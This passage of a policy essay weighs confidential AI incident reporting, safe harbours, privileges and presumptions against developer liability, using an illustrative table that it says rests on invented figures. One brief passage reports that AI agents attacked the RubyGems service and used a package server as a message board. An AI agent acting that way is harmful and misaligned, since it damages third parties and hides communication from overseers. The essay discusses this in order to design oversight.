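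Other rules would protect the company as well as the reporter. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests a safe harbour, a rule that reduces or removes penalties for companies that meet set conditions. Developers that disclosed near misses might receive protection from liability or credit with regulators for good faith. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes Chatzipanagiotis's proposal to separate reporting from liability under the EU AI Act and have independent bodies investigate incidents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points to EU aviation law, which makes reporting mandatory, removes names and protects the people who report from punishment.

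The Linux Foundation's Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would have companies preserve nine categories of evidence after an incident, including prompts, tool calls and human approvals, according to TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines*. The proposal states that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", so a plaintiff could still demand that evidence. TinyFish expects this to discourage companies from taking part. Keeping those rights also makes SAFE the best of these proposals for people who have been harmed.

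Congress has also considered a confidential channel. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would have let developers and the public submit reports but would not have protected whistleblowers. The bill's sponsor has since revised it.

California has adopted confidentiality without immunity. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, describes both as ways that aviation encourages reporting. SB 53 exempts developers' incident reports, their summaries of risks from internal use, and employees' reports from public-records requests. It doesn't lower penalties for developers that report promptly or make their own copies of reports privileged. People who know about an incident can therefore sue and ask for the report, but others may never learn that the incident happened.

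One of the strongest objections to confidential reporting is that it can leave victims uninformed and inaccurate public statements uncorrected. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) note in *Suspicious Minds* that independent researchers only recently discovered that OpenAI's agents had attacked the software service RubyGems in May. A confidential report to a regulator wouldn't by itself have told RubyGems that it had a claim or corrected OpenAI's public count of such incidents, which California says was far too low.

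Trout and colleagues doubt that voluntary reporting would reveal the most important cases, because developers won't share near misses that could damage their reputations. They want a voluntary, anonymised database for ordinary incidents and compulsory disclosure of severe ones. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) defines incidents to include events that could have caused harm, so a compulsory rule that used this definition could cover near misses too.

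Anonymity is also harder to provide in AI than in aviation. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few leading AI developers, and a description of agents using a package server as a message board would identify OpenAI. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends replacing narratives with broad categories that each contain enough reports to hide the source. But the removed details might be the ones another developer needs to prevent the same failure. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) advises governments to start with security incidents, where existing reporting systems offer some experience to build on.

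### Combinations that keep both monitoring and lawsuits

In the earlier example, the developer chose not to monitor because its records would have raised victims' chance of proving their case from 40% to 100%. Monitoring would therefore have cost $7 million on average, compared with $6 million for not monitoring.

Suppose a privilege for the developer's analysis lowered victims' chance of success from 100% to 70% when the developer had monitored. Monitoring would then cost $5.5 million, and the developer would choose it. Suppose instead that a presumption raised victims' chance of success from 40% to 60% when the developer had no records. Not monitoring would then cost $9 million, and the developer would again choose to monitor. The table shows the results for 1,000 developers in the same position.

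| Rule | Do the developers monitor? | Serious harms | Harms without compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | 60 | 36 |
| Privilege for the analysis | Yes | 20 | 6 |
| Presumption when records are missing | Yes | 20 | 0 |

The percentages are invented, but they show that a privilege can leave injured people better off overall by preventing injuries, even though it makes some valid claims harder to win. A presumption does better in this example because it encourages monitoring without hiding anything. It would do worse if courts often applied it to developers whose models had caused no harm.

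The most promising approach is probably to require developers to monitor and keep records, and to apply a presumption against those that don't. To limit the loss of privacy, the duty could cover flagged conversations and a random sample of the rest, with exceptions for data that the developer must delete by law. Injured people could obtain the logs, and a developer that followed the rules wouldn't face the presumption.

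Lawmakers could add a narrow privilege for studies that a developer sends to an independent safety organisation, as long as the developer keeps the logs. The developer should lose that privilege if it makes a public claim that the study contradicts. Otherwise it could advertise a low failure rate while keeping its explanation of a higher measured rate confidential.

A regulator could also reduce government fines without blocking private lawsuits. It could limit the reductions to developers that report a fault promptly, fix it, notify the people affected and correct any public statement it contradicts. California's air regulator already offers up to 75% off penalties to companies that disclose illegal software in vehicles, such as programs that cheat emissions tests. The environmental evidence suggests that such offers work best when companies expect inspections. Outside audits might partly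 create that expectation if auditors chose which records to examine.

Combining broad immunity with confidential reports would be the worst option for injured people, because they might never learn why they were harmed and couldn't recover damages if they did.
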